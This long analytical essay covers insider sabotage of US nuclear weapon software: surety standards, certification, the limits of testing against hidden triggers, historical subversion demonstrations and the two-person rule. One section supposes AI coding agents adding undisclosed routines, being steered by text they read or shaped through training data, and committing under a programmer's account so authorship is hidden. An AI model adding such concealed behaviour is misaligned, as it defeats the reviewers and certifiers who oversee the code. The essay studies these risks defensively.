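# Insider sabotage and separation of duties in nuclear weapon software, and what carries over to military AI models

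## Nuclear-critical software and the people who build it

Nuclear-critical software is software that can affect the signals that ready a nuclear weapon for use, or that can keep the weapon from returning to a safe state. Some of the people who write it could turn against the system they work on. An insider is a person with authorised access who uses it to do harm, whether willingly or under pressure. The harm at issue here is a planted function, which is behaviour that a developer deliberately builds into a system and hides from those who authorise it. Nuclear programmes have controls against planted functions. Armed forces that train neural networks face a related problem, because the hidden behaviour may be stored in numbers that nobody can interpret.

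Much of what outsiders can learn about the nuclear controls comes from one 60-page manual, the US Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020). The manual is public, and the Air Force's own programmes must follow it.

### From a human decision to a weapon

*DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) names the President as the sole authority for the use of US nuclear weapons. An order travels down to a crew, and a crew member turns a switch, presses a button or enters a code. In DAFMAN 91-119, the Air Force calls that act human intent and the signals that follow from it critical signals. Most of these signals are data passed between pieces of software or messages on a digital bus. There are seven kinds, and each deliberately helps to switch on a function that readies the weapon or to switch one off for safety.

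| Critical signal | What happens |
|---|---|
| Authorise | An operator enters a code in the Permissive Action Link, a coded lock on the weapon, or uses a similar mechanism |
| Prearm | An operator gives the initial consent at the start of a nuclear mission; the crew can still reverse it |
| Launch | The rocket motors of a ground-launched missile start |
| Release | The weapon separates from the aircraft |
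| Arm | The weapon reaches a state in which a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system |
| Navigation validation | The system confirms the target's location before it enables the fuze, and protects the targeting data |
| Safing command | The operator or the system puts the weapon in a state where the final irreversible step cannot cause a nuclear detonation |

The crew can change its mind until launch or release, which are irreversible. If it does, the software has to undo what it has done. Unlike the other commands, the safing command doesn't need a human request, because the Air Force treats the human intent behind it as implicit. The system should send it when the crew withdraws consent, when a fault threatens the other signals, or when circumstances change so that a detonation would go against the crew's intent.

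About twice a year, the Air Force exercises part of this chain with real missiles. *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (Eurasia Review, 2026) describes a September 2026 test in which engineers isolated Minuteman III launch facilities at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana from the rest of the force, and operators aboard a Navy E-6B aircraft sent test commands to them. The test ran from day-to-day operations up to the signal that would ignite the first stage. Such a test gives good evidence that the right command produces the right response, but much weaker evidence about what the software would do with an input nobody thought to send.

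The US Air Force manual describes two ways software can fail the people at either end of the chain. It can bypass human intent by creating or passing on a critical signal that nobody authorised, or it can fail to carry out human intent by not creating or passing on a safing command. A lost launch signal counts as neither. The Air Force treats it as a loss of reliability but generally not of safety, because a weapon that does nothing has not gone off without permission.

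That choice means the manual gives little attention to an insider who might want the weapon to fail when the President orders its use, since a check built around unauthorised signals is not designed to catch him. The wider rules do cover this kind of sabotage. The Department of Defense includes "degradation of weapon effectiveness" among the things its surety programme exists to prevent, and the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* lists "subversion of weapon functionality" as something to stop.

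A component on the path of a critical signal counts as nuclear-critical only if its designers gave it the ability to interpret the signal, or if it could alter the signal in a way that wrongly triggers a critical function or blocks the return to safety. The Air Force gives the example of a converter that changes a prearm signal from one digital form to another. If the signal is encrypted and the converter has no means of interpreting it, the worst the converter can do is corrupt it, and the receiver will detect that. Designers can therefore decide, to a fair extent, how much of their code is nuclear-critical, and the manual encourages them to keep that amount small.

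The path also begins only when the operator enters the targeting data. That entry establishes human intent, so the manual does not require nuclear safety certification for aircraft mission planning software. This reasoning holds as long as the operator judges the data and does not just copy it. Software that shapes the crew's beliefs, and so its decisions, can matter a great deal without touching a critical signal.

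### The four surety standards

Nuclear surety is the American term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together. The Department of Defense builds it on four standards. Each requires "positive measures", meaning procedures, safeguards and design features in combination, and in the 2024 wording they are there to prevent:

1. a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident or incident, or from one that a crew has jettisoned;
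2. deliberate prearming, arming, launching or releasing, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. inadvertent prearming, arming, launching or releasing, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. unauthorised access or actions, by physical or digital means, that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised prearming, arming, launching or release.

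A hostile developer threatens the second standard, on deliberate unauthorised use. The standards on accidents and inadvertent signals cover unintended events such as crashes, fires, stray currents, bugs and slips of the hand. A planted function that sends a prearm signal on some hidden condition is deliberate, even if the developer wrote it years earlier and has since left the programme, and no competent authority directed it. The Department of Defense's definition of deliberate unauthorised use is broad enough to include this, because it covers any intentional prearming, arming, launch, release or yield that the proper command authority has not approved.

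The crew would see the same thing whether a weapon prearmed itself because of a bug or because someone had arranged it. The two cases differ in how the code came to be there and in whether it was written to behave normally during tests.

The department also defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that it will not occur. Anyone judging the controls against insiders should use that standard.

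The fourth standard is the one that has changed. Its older form, which the Air Force still prints in DAFMAN 91-119, asked only for "adequate security" of nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) supports this for at least part of that time, since its standards on accidents and deliberate use are worded almost as they are today. The department attributed the update to its growing reliance on digital technology.

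The new words matter for developers. The instruction defines "access" as close physical proximity to a weapon, which a programmer in a distant office does not have. "Unauthorised actions" by "digital means" could cover what that programmer does to the code, since the department's definition of digital means includes software and firmware. On that reading, a planted function now violates the fourth standard as well as the second.

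### Which rules are in force

The older wording most likely still governs Air Force software in practice, though. Under the 2024 instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the department publishes implementing rules and the services revise their own. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a policy directive of 8 January, cites the 2024 instruction but still lists the department's January 2014 safety manual beside it. DAFMAN 91-119 has the old fourth standard.

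DAFMAN 91-119 dates from 11 March 2020, when it replaced a 2012 edition. The Air Force amended it on 9 August 2022. The amendment defined "nuclear critical software" consistently, stressed the safing command, clarified how independent the checkers must be from the developers, and added an attachment on continuous delivery, the practice of releasing software in frequent small updates.

The Air Force has been rewriting its nuclear safety design criteria. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a three-day session at which more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, industry and other government bodies worked on a new text. The Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the session to June 2025 and says publication was expected later that year. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications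 site still carried the old text, so the edition in force, as far as the public record shows, is that of March 2020 with the changes of August 2022. One aim of the rewrite is to give programmes more flexibility, and Colonel Andrew Lazar, chief of the division in charge, promised help with compliance "without slowing you down". Outsiders cannot yet tell how that will affect the slower checks.

All of this material is American, and most of it concerns the Air Force. The Department of Defense leaves each military department to set its own design criteria, so the Navy must have its own rules for its missile submarines, but little is public about how it guards their software. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction also covers "allied nuclear weapon systems" that use US weapons. Even less is public about the software controls of Britain, France, Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states.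 At least five of the documents behind the 2024 instruction are marked as classified, including the manual on weapon security and the instruction on controlling use.

### Who writes, checks and certifies

The Air Force's acquisition chief appoints a programme manager, who works through a system programme office and has final responsibility for meeting the manual's requirements. Many of the programmes belong to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center in New Mexico. These include a new cruise missile, variants of the B61 bomb, the Sentinel missile that is to replace Minuteman III, and many command and communications systems (Malone, 2026, *AFNWC celebrates 20 years of innovation, integration*).

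The programme office designates a development organisation, often a contractor, to write the software. Where the rules require it, the office also designates a separate verification organisation to check the software before certification. The certifying office, which is the nuclear weapons safety branch of the Air Force Safety Center, oversees both. It decides which requirements apply and which kind of check each component needs. Only the strictest kind looks for deliberate sabotage. The certifying office must also agree that the verification organisation is independent. This approval matters because the programme office chooses the verification organisation and also has a schedule to meet.

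The certifying office judges hardware and software differently. The US Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023) amends the companion manual for whole weapon systems. Under that manual, the office certifies the hardware design but does not have to confirm that a factory built the parts to match. For software, a programme may field only the certified configuration, and someone has to show that the fielded software is identical to it. A programme that cannot meet a requirement may apply for a deviation.

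Two other agencies certify their own software. The National Security Agency, which makes US government codes, certifies the software, such as keys and algorithms, in the equipment it provides. The Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration designs and builds the warheads, certifies the software in its equipment. The Air Force accepts both agencies' software without certifying it again, provided it runs in the same environment in which the agency qualified it, including the same processor and compiler. If Energy Department software performs nuclear functions on hardware that the Air Force maintains, the Air Force also certifies that software.

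This follows a principle that the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) calls "dual-Agency judgment and responsibility" for surety. The department's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026), approved on the same day in August, governs the joint work. (Department of War is the current administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Because responsibility is split, outsiders cannot learn from the Air Force manual how the other two agencies watch for insider threats among their own programmers.

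### Code, data and weights

Programmers write source code, which is text that other programmers can read. For new nuclear software, the US Air Force recommends only three languages: Ada, C and C++. A compiler translates the source code into object code, the machine instructions that a processor runs, which people can read only slowly and with special tools. Developers keep the source code in a repository, which records each change, who made it and when. Reviewers mostly read the source code, but the aircraft runs the object code, so someone has to check that the object code came from that source code. The Air Force also counts the designs of programmable chips as software, along with scripts, configuration files, data files and "external parameters" that affect how a weapon system operates.

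A neural network is built differently. Engineers first choose, clean and label the training examples, a step called data curation. They then write a fairly short program that defines a long chain of multiplications and additions, whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, the program takes an example, computes an output, and calculates a score, called the loss, for how far that output is from the desired one. It works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* is a small step size. After many rounds, the engineers stop training and keep the weights.

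Training data, training and weights correspond only partly to source code, the compiler and object code, respectively. With some labour, an engineer can trace a machine instruction back to the line of source code that produced it. A weight can't be traced to a single training example in this way, because thousands of them raised or lowered it. The people who can influence a model also include those who collect and label data, who may never have written code.

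DAFMAN 91-119 does not mention machine learning. On a plain reading, the manual would still cover the weights of a network that handled critical signals, either as "external parameters" or as a data file. How such a network could meet the manual's other requirements is a separate question.

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article, the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems. TechRadar's *US Air Force wants AI help to keep its Minuteman III nukes* describes a recent public example, the Air Force's search for an AI agent to bring together maintenance records and design drawings from about 60 disconnected systems, with no role in launching the missiles. It would send no critical signals, but it could still give a maintenance crew the wrong drawing.

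## Planted functions, errors and outside attacks

In the definition of a planted function, the "developer" can be anyone whose work lets them change what the software does, including designers, testers and build machine administrators as well as programmers. "Deliberately" means that this person knows what the change will do, whatever the motive. "Those who authorise it" are the people whose approval the system needs, which for US Air Force nuclear software means above all the certifying office. "Behaviour" includes failing to act, such as never sending a safing command.

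| Event | Who causes it | What happens to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Planted function | Someone with authorised access to the design, code, tools or tests | It contains behaviour that this person chose and concealed |
| Honest error | The same kind of person, without meaning to | It contains behaviour that nobody chose |
| Outside intrusion | Someone without authorised access | The intruder exploits a flaw that already exists, or breaks in and changes the code |
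| Theft of code | An insider or an outsider | It stays the same, but someone else now has a copy |
| Misuse by an operator | A crew member or maintainer | It stays the same and does what its designers intended, for someone who had no right to ask |

A planted function is hardest to tell from an honest error, because both can consist of the same instructions. Anderson, Irvine and Schell, in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*, note that many serious security bugs could just as easily be sabotage as mistakes. To find out which, an investigator has to look outside the code, at who made the change, what they said about it at the time and whether they gained from it.

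An intruder who breaks into a contractor's repository can plant the same code as a hostile employee. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2003 attack on the source code of Linux, a widely used operating system, as a sign that attackers find this route attractive. Vetting staff does not stop an intruder, but having a second person examine every change might catch code planted by either.

Theft and sabotage also overlap less than they may seem to. *Insider Threats in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Trzeciak and Costa, 2014) treats sabotage, fraud, theft of intellectual property and espionage as separate categories, partly because different people commit them in different ways. A thief leaves the weapon's software unchanged, although someone who has studied stolen code can better judge where a change would go unnoticed.

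### Hard cases

If a programmer finds a colleague's error, sees a use for it and keeps quiet, it makes sense to count the error as planted from the moment he decides to conceal it. Although he did not create it, the certifying office ends up approving behaviour that a developer knowingly kept from it. A programmer who knows about a fault and can't be bothered to report it is merely negligent. Trzeciak and Costa describe insiders who exploited weaknesses they had reported earlier, in organisations that tracked such reports badly. Those weaknesses were not planted functions, because the insiders had told the people in charge.

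A developer can also plant a function by removing or disabling code. *Programming Techniques Used as an Insider Attack Tool* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008) describes an IT manager at a state agency who disabled a single line of source code that notified the security office whenever anyone used a certain system function. With the notices gone, he altered records undetected and ran a fraud for more than two years. A reviewer who looks only for suspicious additions would miss a change like this. In nuclear software, the equivalent would be a missing check on a prearm signal, or a safing command that the software no longer sends when a fault occurs.

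Coercion changes how much blame a developer deserves, but the function is still planted. A developer who adds code because a foreign service is threatening his family knows what the code does and hides it, and the certifying office faces the same danger as if he had done it for money. Anderson and colleagues expect that one person will usually plant the function and another, who may have paid or persuaded the first, will later use it. *A Demonstration of the Subversion Threat* (Anderson, 2002) repeats an earlier warning that a skilled attacker could steer a whole development team without its members realising what they were helping to build. The members of such a team are not hostile insiders, but whoever steered them has planted a function.

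When a manager orders a function, whether it counts as planted depends on who knows about it. If a contractor's executive tells programmers to add an undocumented maintenance mode and leave it out of the documents that go to the certifying office, the function is planted, even if everyone at the company thinks it harmless and even if the programme office knows about it. If the authorities that approve the weapon know about a feature and keep it from the crew and the public, it is a classified feature rather than a planted one, though it may be a bad idea. Orders from a manager are a problem for any control that relies on two employees watching each other, because both may report to that manager.

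### Code from an AI agent

An AI coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that writes, runs and edits code with little step-by-step direction. An agent asked to fix a timing fault might also add a routine that nobody requested. Trzeciak and Costa define a malicious insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who intentionally misuses authorised access. Their definition of an unintentional insider covers the same people. An agent fits neither definition, although it may have the same access to the code as the programmer who uses it.

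If the programmer told the agent to add the routine and then concealed it, the programmer planted it and the agent was a tool. If an outsider manipulated the agent through text it read while working, the case resembles an intrusion. Someone could also have shaped the agent's behaviour earlier, through its training data. If no hostile person was behind the routine, it is unclear whether "deliberately" applies, because people disagree about whether such systems have intentions in the relevant sense.

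The certifying office can do its work without settling that argument, but it needs to know whether the software contains behaviour that no requirement calls for and no developer has disclosed. Under a cautious rule, the office would treat such behaviour as planted until someone had explained it, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Coding agents often add harmless extras, and reviewers would have to spend time on all of them. An agent that works under a programmer's account also puts the programmer's name on its changes, so the change record no longer shows whether a person wrote the code.

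### Why passing every test does not settle the matter

A functional test gives the software an input and compares the result with what the requirements call for. The argument that a perfect score cannot show that nobody planted anything has four premises:

1. Testers try a limited set of inputs and conditions, which they draw mostly from the requirements.
2. The software could meet vastly more inputs and conditions in service than anyone can try.
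3. A developer can make a planted function wait for a condition that the testers are very unlikely to try.
4. Until that condition occurs, the software produces the same results as it would without the planted function.

It follows that a sabotaged system and a clean one would both pass, so the pass gives almost no help in telling them apart. Probability makes this precise. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the software contains a planted function after it passes are the earlier odds multiplied by

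P(pass | planted) / P(pass | clean).

Suppose clean software always passes, the hidden condition is one particular 64-bit value, and testers try a billion different values at random. Their chance of hitting it is about 10⁹ / 2⁶⁴, or one in 18 billion. The ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, and passing the tests barely changes the odds.

Anderson compares the hidden condition to a cryptographic key, which its designer can make as long as he likes. He adds that even if testers trigger the condition by accident, they may not notice, because they do not know what effect to look for.

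The third and fourth premises are open to question. The third requires a way to deliver the condition to the software in service, which is difficult if a component accepts only a few short messages and keeps no memory of earlier ones. The fourth is true of the software's results, but a dormant function still takes up memory, may change how long an operation takes, and exists somewhere in the instructions that the processor runs. The argument therefore applies only to functional testing, and someone who reads the code might still find the function.

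Measuring test coverage, meaning how much of the code ran during the tests, helps to find planted functions. Engineers on safety-critical projects often require every line to run at least once, and one might argue that this closes the gap because any hidden code must then have run too. A block of code that no test reaches shows up as untested, and someone then has to explain what it is for, which would expose a crude planted function.

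But running every line is much easier than trying every input. Anderson borrows an example from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a sealed device that adds two 72-bit numbers. There are 2¹⁴⁴ possible pairs, or about 2 × 10⁴³, and a tester who checked a billion a second would need around 7 × 10²⁶ years. A few well-chosen sums might exercise every circuit in the adder, yet the device could still give a wrong answer for a single pair that nobody tried. Similarly, a line of code can run correctly thousands of times in testing and misbehave for one value. Running every line of the source code also does not check instructions that a tampered compiler adds afterwards.

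Exhaustive testing works on very small components. A computer can quickly try all 65,536 possible inputs to a converter that has a 16-bit input and no memory. If the converter can also read a 64-bit clock, there are 2⁸⁰ combinations, and testing them at a billion per second would take about 38 million years. This is one more reason for the Air Force to keep the nuclear-critical part of its software small.

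Anderson goes further and calls security tests "worthless" for assuring that a system contains no planted functions. That is right for a function with a well-chosen hidden condition, but not for every kind of sabotage. The disabled security notice at the state agency had no hidden condition, so a test that used the function and checked for the notice would have detected the sabotage. Cappelli and colleagues say that regression testing, in which independent testers repeat earlier tests after each change, can be effective against deliberately malicious code as well as mistakes. Functional tests are much better at finding required behaviour that someone has removed than extra behaviour that someone has added.

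### From Multics to Anderson's demonstration

Air Force officers understood much of this by the early 1970s. The Air Force wanted to know whether Multics, an operating system that let many people share one computer, could keep users with different security clearances apart. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) reports on an attempt to defeat the system's protections between March 1972 and June 1973. Karger and Schell looked for accidental flaws and also considered what an attacker could do by adding new ones. Anderson credits their report with describing a compiler that secretly inserts a way around security checks, a decade before the idea became famous.

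The report changed priorities in a way that a list of bugs would not have. Karger and Schell's later commentary, *Thirty Years Later*, treated the demonstration of subversion as more important than any single flaw. Anderson and colleagues, citing their work, report that some of the functions planted in demonstrations from this period were so well hidden that the manufacturer could not find them even after the testers had told it that they existed and how they worked.

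According to Multicians, a website by people who worked on Multics, nobody ever discovered a back door (a concealed way past the security checks) in the later version of the system, which ran on a computer called the 6180. The designers of that version had moved crucial security features into hardware and fixed many software bugs. The lack of discoveries gives only a little reassurance, and more about clumsy sabotage than skilled sabotage, because a well-hidden back door would also have gone undiscovered.

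Schell (2013) brought this worry to a wider military audience in *Computer Security*, an essay first published in 1979. It opens with a fictional KGB officer telling his colleagues that breaking into American computers is the greatest intelligence success since wartime codebreaking. Schell also explained that deliberate flaws are harder to find than accidental ones because they stay dormant until an attacker activates them and their makers design them to escape detection.

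Philip Myers named this problem subversion in his June 1980 master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Subversion: The Neglected Aspect of Computer Security*, which *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I* lists as a foundational document. He defined subversion as secretly and systematically weakening a system's controls, at any time in its life, so that someone can reach its resources or information without permission or without being noticed. He distinguished it from inadvertent disclosure, where information leaks by accident or human error, and from penetration, where an attacker exploits an existing flaw. A penetrator depends on that flaw being there and staying unfixed, whereas a subverter creates one while the system is being designed, built, delivered or maintained.

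Myers's term, "subversion", only partly overlaps with "planted function". Subversion can be the work of an outsider who gets into the development facility, whereas a planted function comes from a developer. Myers was also concerned mainly with access to information. A planted function in a nuclear weapon might produce a prearm signal or suppress a safing command when a hidden condition is met, without giving anyone access to anything. A 1983 article by Grant and Riche, which Anderson summarises, is closer to the weapons case. It describes hypothetical sabotage of naval systems that would make communications fail or show false information during a conflict.

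Anderson, a US Navy officer studying at the same school, built a working example to show how easy subversion is. He added eleven statements, split between two unrelated areas, to the core of Linux, which contains millions of lines. A single specially marked network message gave a chosen user access to every file on a server, regardless of file permissions. Another message restored normal behaviour. The server worked normally for everyone else throughout, and no administrator had to run anything or make a mistake.

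Anderson planted the code openly, without seriously trying to disguise it, and acknowledged that someone reading the source code could find it. His experiment therefore shows that someone with ordinary programming skills can build a powerful hidden function. His claim that a professional could hide one from reviewers rests on argument and on the 1970s demonstrations. Linux was also a general-purpose system with a very large amount of code, unlike a small, heavily checked component on the path of a critical signal.

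This line of work also comes from a small group of people. Schell took part in the Multics evaluation, wrote the 1979 essay, co-advised Anderson's thesis and co-wrote the later article with Anderson. The literature therefore provides fewer independent confirmations than the number of titles suggests, though the argument about testing holds whoever makes it.

### What real insiders have done

The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies computer security incidents, offers better evidence about actual insiders. In 2008 Cappelli and colleagues reviewed more than 200 insider cases in its database and found 15 in which the insider had used programming techniques. Only two of the 15 were programmers, so an organisation that watched only its programmers would have missed most of them. The others were five system administrators, two technical managers, two consultants, two students,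 a salesman and a computer technician.

Ten of the 15 wanted revenge on their employer and four wanted money. Six used logic bombs, which are pieces of code that do damage on a set date or after a set event. One administrator, who feared being laid off, set his to wipe more than 70 servers on his next birthday, about six months away. A programming error stopped it from working. He allegedly corrected the error so that the bomb would run a year later, but a colleague investigating another problem found it first. In another case, two lines of code that a programmer had added to his company's main product began corrupting customers' communications five months after he left. He had submitted the change from his boss's computer under his boss's username, so the record showed his boss as the author.

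Dark Reading (2007), reporting on a talk by two CERT experts, mentions a developer whose malicious code first ran a year after he wrote it. Such delays matter for nuclear software because a weapon system can stay in service for decades, long after its programmers have left. But insiders do not always need a delay. The manager who disabled the security notice benefited as soon as the change went into use.

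Cappelli and colleagues concluded that change controls "may have" detected the insider's modification before the organisation deployed it in each of the 15 cases. Some of the organisations already had tools that recorded changes to critical software. These tools failed because they let someone release software without a second person's approval, or because nobody checked the records for unauthorised changes.

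The finding is still a judgement made after the attacks, and the researchers did not test it by adding controls and trying the attacks again. Some cases also do not fit the definition of a planted function, such as those of the student who captured his professor's password and the salesman who installed a virus that recorded keystrokes. The study has 15 cases but prints 16 case summaries, and in one of them, according to the study, the insider may not have used programming techniques.

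More seriously, the database can contain only insiders who were caught. According to Dark Reading, 74% of the organisations that had suffered an insider attack never reported it to the police. The same article describes a company that lost $691 million over five years because an employee had modified source code. He could also change the reports that might have exposed him. A vengeful insider usually wants to cause damage and may not care if people notice it, whereas a foreign intelligence service would want its work to stay hidden for years. The CERT cases are therefore good evidence about vengeful insiders but provide little evidence about people working for a foreign intelligence service.

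Trzeciak and Costa report that in some CERT cases, software testers made unauthorised changes to source code and exploited them once the software was in use. A nuclear weapon verification organisation that can edit the code it checks has the same opportunity.

No planted function in a nuclear weapon programme appears to have been publicly confirmed. When Anderson and colleagues set out to prove that subversion was a real threat, their most dramatic example was industrial. They wrote that in the 1980s the United States let Soviet agents obtain sabotaged control systems for an oil pipeline, and that these systems later caused a huge explosion. Their source for the explosion is a 2004 account by William Safire, which is thin support for such a large claim. Even if the story is true, the saboteur was a hostile supplier, not one of the pipeline operator's own developers.

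Secrecy makes the absence of a nuclear case hard to interpret. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*, reports that President Obama ordered a cyber review of US land-based missiles in 2010 and that its findings were still classified. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for the Pentagon to immediately create a programme to support cyber certification of nuclear forces, and it named insider threats among the dangers to cover. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had taken control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools, largely undetected. Its staff confirmed that the study included nuclear systems, but the public report did not say which systems had failed or how.

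## Separation of duties and the two-person rule

Some of the organisations in the CERT cases let one person change their software and release it without anyone else's approval. The usual remedy is separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one can complete it alone. In an accounts office, for example, the clerk who approves a bill does not sign the cheque that pays it. Stealing money with a fake bill then takes two dishonest clerks, or one dishonest clerk and a colleague who signs without checking the bill.

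Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s under the name separation of privilege and compared it to a lock with two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, trick or betrayal can open the lock. The same principle is behind the requirement that two people both give the correct command before a nuclear weapon can fire.

An organisation can assign roles permanently, so that some clerks only approve bills and others only sign cheques, or it can let people swap roles as long as nobody does both jobs for the same bill. Software teams usually let people swap, so a programmer may write one change and review a colleague's. The system must then track who did what to each change, but it can only record which account was used. The programmer who submitted code under his boss's username could then have approved it under his own, and the record would have shown two people. Similarly,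 if a programmer tells an AI coding agent to write a change and then approves it himself, the repository may list an author and a reviewer although only one person took part.

Separation of duties differs from least privilege, which gives each person only the access the job needs. A programmer who can edit only the navigation code has little privilege, but he can still plant a function in that code on his own. Separation of duties also differs from independent verification, in which a separate body checks the finished product. The checkers may find the planted function, but the programmer didn't need anyone else's agreement to add it.

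Redundancy is close to the opposite of the two-person rule. A redundant system has several people or parts that can each do the whole job, so the job still gets done if one fails. Suppose two officers each have a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly sending a command, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either officer can send it alone, the chance of a wrongful command is about one in 500. If both must send it, the chance is one in a million. But a rightful command now fails if either officer fails to send it, which is acceptable to an organisation that treats a weapon that does nothing as unreliable but safe.

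### The Air Force's two-person concept

The US Air Force's main version of this is the two-person concept. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) set out the rules until March 2020, when a longer instruction, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), replaced it. The service amended the newer instruction in April 2022. Most of the rules stayed the same, but the stated aim became more modest. The 2013 aim was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. The newer aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts and procedures.

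The rules centre on no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. A guard who is only standing in the room does not count as one of them. Units mark these zones on the inside only, so that nobody outside can tell where they are. A commander authorises each member of a team, and a supervisor verifies that the member meets the requirements. Members must have passed the screening for nuclear duties, completed surety training, and been assigned to that particular task. They must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to "promptly detect" a wrong act by the other person.

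Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team, and the person controlling entry to a zone may not pair with someone inside it. The Air Force also bars anyone with Sigma 14 access from teams that can reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is an Energy Department category for information on how someone might defeat a weapon's protections against deliberate unauthorised use. The aim is presumably to deny people who know how to misuse a weapon the chance to do it. Knowledge and access cannot be separated so cleanly in software development, because the person who writes a component usually knows its weak points better than anyone.

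A lone person in a no-lone zone violates the two-person rule if he has the chance to tamper, whether or not he does, and everyone who notices must report it. A team member who steps briefly out of sight does not violate the rule if he could not touch the weapon from there. An emergency that threatens people or the weapon can justify departing from the rule, but the Air Force does not count war exercises as emergencies.

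Where constant watching is impractical, the Air Force divides knowledge among people. During some maintenance at missile launch control points, for example, crews remove all critical components and secure the entrance with two combination locks, and no individual may know both combinations. In one variant, the team also fits a numbered seal and confirms the number with someone off site when closing the seal and again when breaking it. Seals are issued daily, and nobody may keep spares at the site.

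### Stored software

A critical component is a part that the Air Force has certified and identified as critical in its Master Nuclear Certification List. The National Security Agency may request this status for software it produces for nuclear weapons. Software with this status is subject to the same storage rules as hardware. A unit can keep it in a concrete vault or an approved container inside a no-lone zone, with two locks that no one person can open and alarms that report to a separate, constantly staffed post. The unit can instead use approved tamper indicators, which show whether anyone has reached the inside of the component.

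Seals and indicators may fail to reveal tampering. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford, describes a test of 120 types of seal in common commercial and government use. The testers defeated all 120 without detection under the inspection routines in use, in about five minutes on average, with materials from a hardware shop. The Air Force requires approval for the indicators it uses, which may be better than the seals in that test.

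The larger limit is timing. According to the Air Force, the two-person concept protects "a part of" each critical component's life. That protection may last from production to destruction, or cover only some period in between. A vault protects a finished copy of the software against later tampering, but it also preserves any function a developer planted before certification.

### Watching a bolt and reading a change

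Extending the two-person rule back to writing code means replacing the second technician with a colleague who reviews each change before it enters the product. The reviewer's job is less like the technician's than it seems.

The Air Force requires crews to carry out nuclear surety procedures exactly as written, so when one technician tightens a bolt on a weapon, the second knows what the next movement should be. He sees a wrong movement as it happens and can stop it. Training can also prepare him for the mistakes that matter, because a bolt can be mishandled in only a limited number of ways.

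A reviewer has no text that shows what the code should look like, because two programmers given the same requirement will write different code, and both versions may be right. The effect of a change can also depend on code elsewhere. Anderson split his planted code between two parts of Linux, so a reviewer who saw only one part would have had to guess at the other. Ordinary software practice has no equivalent of the supervisor's duty to confirm that the second person could recognise a wrong act.

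Code has an advantage over a bolt because many people can read the same change a year later, whereas nobody can go back and watch the technician's hand. This only helps if they do read it. In a no-lone zone, anyone who looks in can see that a partner is missing. A repository can be set to block a change until a second account approves it, but the approval doesn't show whether the person behind the account read anything.

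### How much a second person helps

In an example with invented figures, a team has 50 developers, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being malicious, independently of the others. Every malicious developer tries to plant a function.

| Who has to be involved | Chance that a function gets in |
|---|---|
| One malicious developer, acting alone | 0.5% |
| Two malicious developers who happen to be on the same team | 0.0012% |
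| One malicious developer and a colleague he recruits, which works 1% of the time | 0.005% |
| One malicious developer and a reviewer who approves unread, which happens 20% of the time | 0.1% |

The 0.5% is the chance that the team has at least one malicious member, 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰. For two malicious members, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible pairs, and the chance that both people in a given pair are malicious is one in 100 million. The other two rows are 0.5% multiplied by 1% and by 20%.

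On paper, requiring a second person cuts the risk by a factor of about 400. With a reviewer who skips one change in five, it cuts the risk by a factor of only five. Careless review in this example is 20 times as dangerous as recruitment. That comparison depends only on how likely a malicious developer is to meet an inattentive reviewer rather than a willing accomplice. The number of malicious developers doesn't affect it, because both rows start from the same 0.5%. Recruiting is also riskier for the developer, since the colleague may report the approach. Sending a change to someone who doesn't read it doesn't carry that risk.

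The example optimistically assumes that reviewers catch every planted function they read. If they catch only half of those, 60% of all planted functions get through and the risk is 0.3%, so the second person cuts it by less than half.

The risk also depends on whether the carelessness is spread evenly. Suppose the 20% comes from ten developers who never read what they review, while the rest always do. If the malicious developer can choose his reviewer, he picks one of the ten and the risk is back to 0.5%. If a computer assigns reviewers at random, the risk stays near 0.1%. He may also be able to choose when to act. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian nuclear institute that had two radiation monitors on the way to its vault. Work in the next building set off the more sensitive one every Thursday, so staff switched it off on Thursdays, and every insider knew this.

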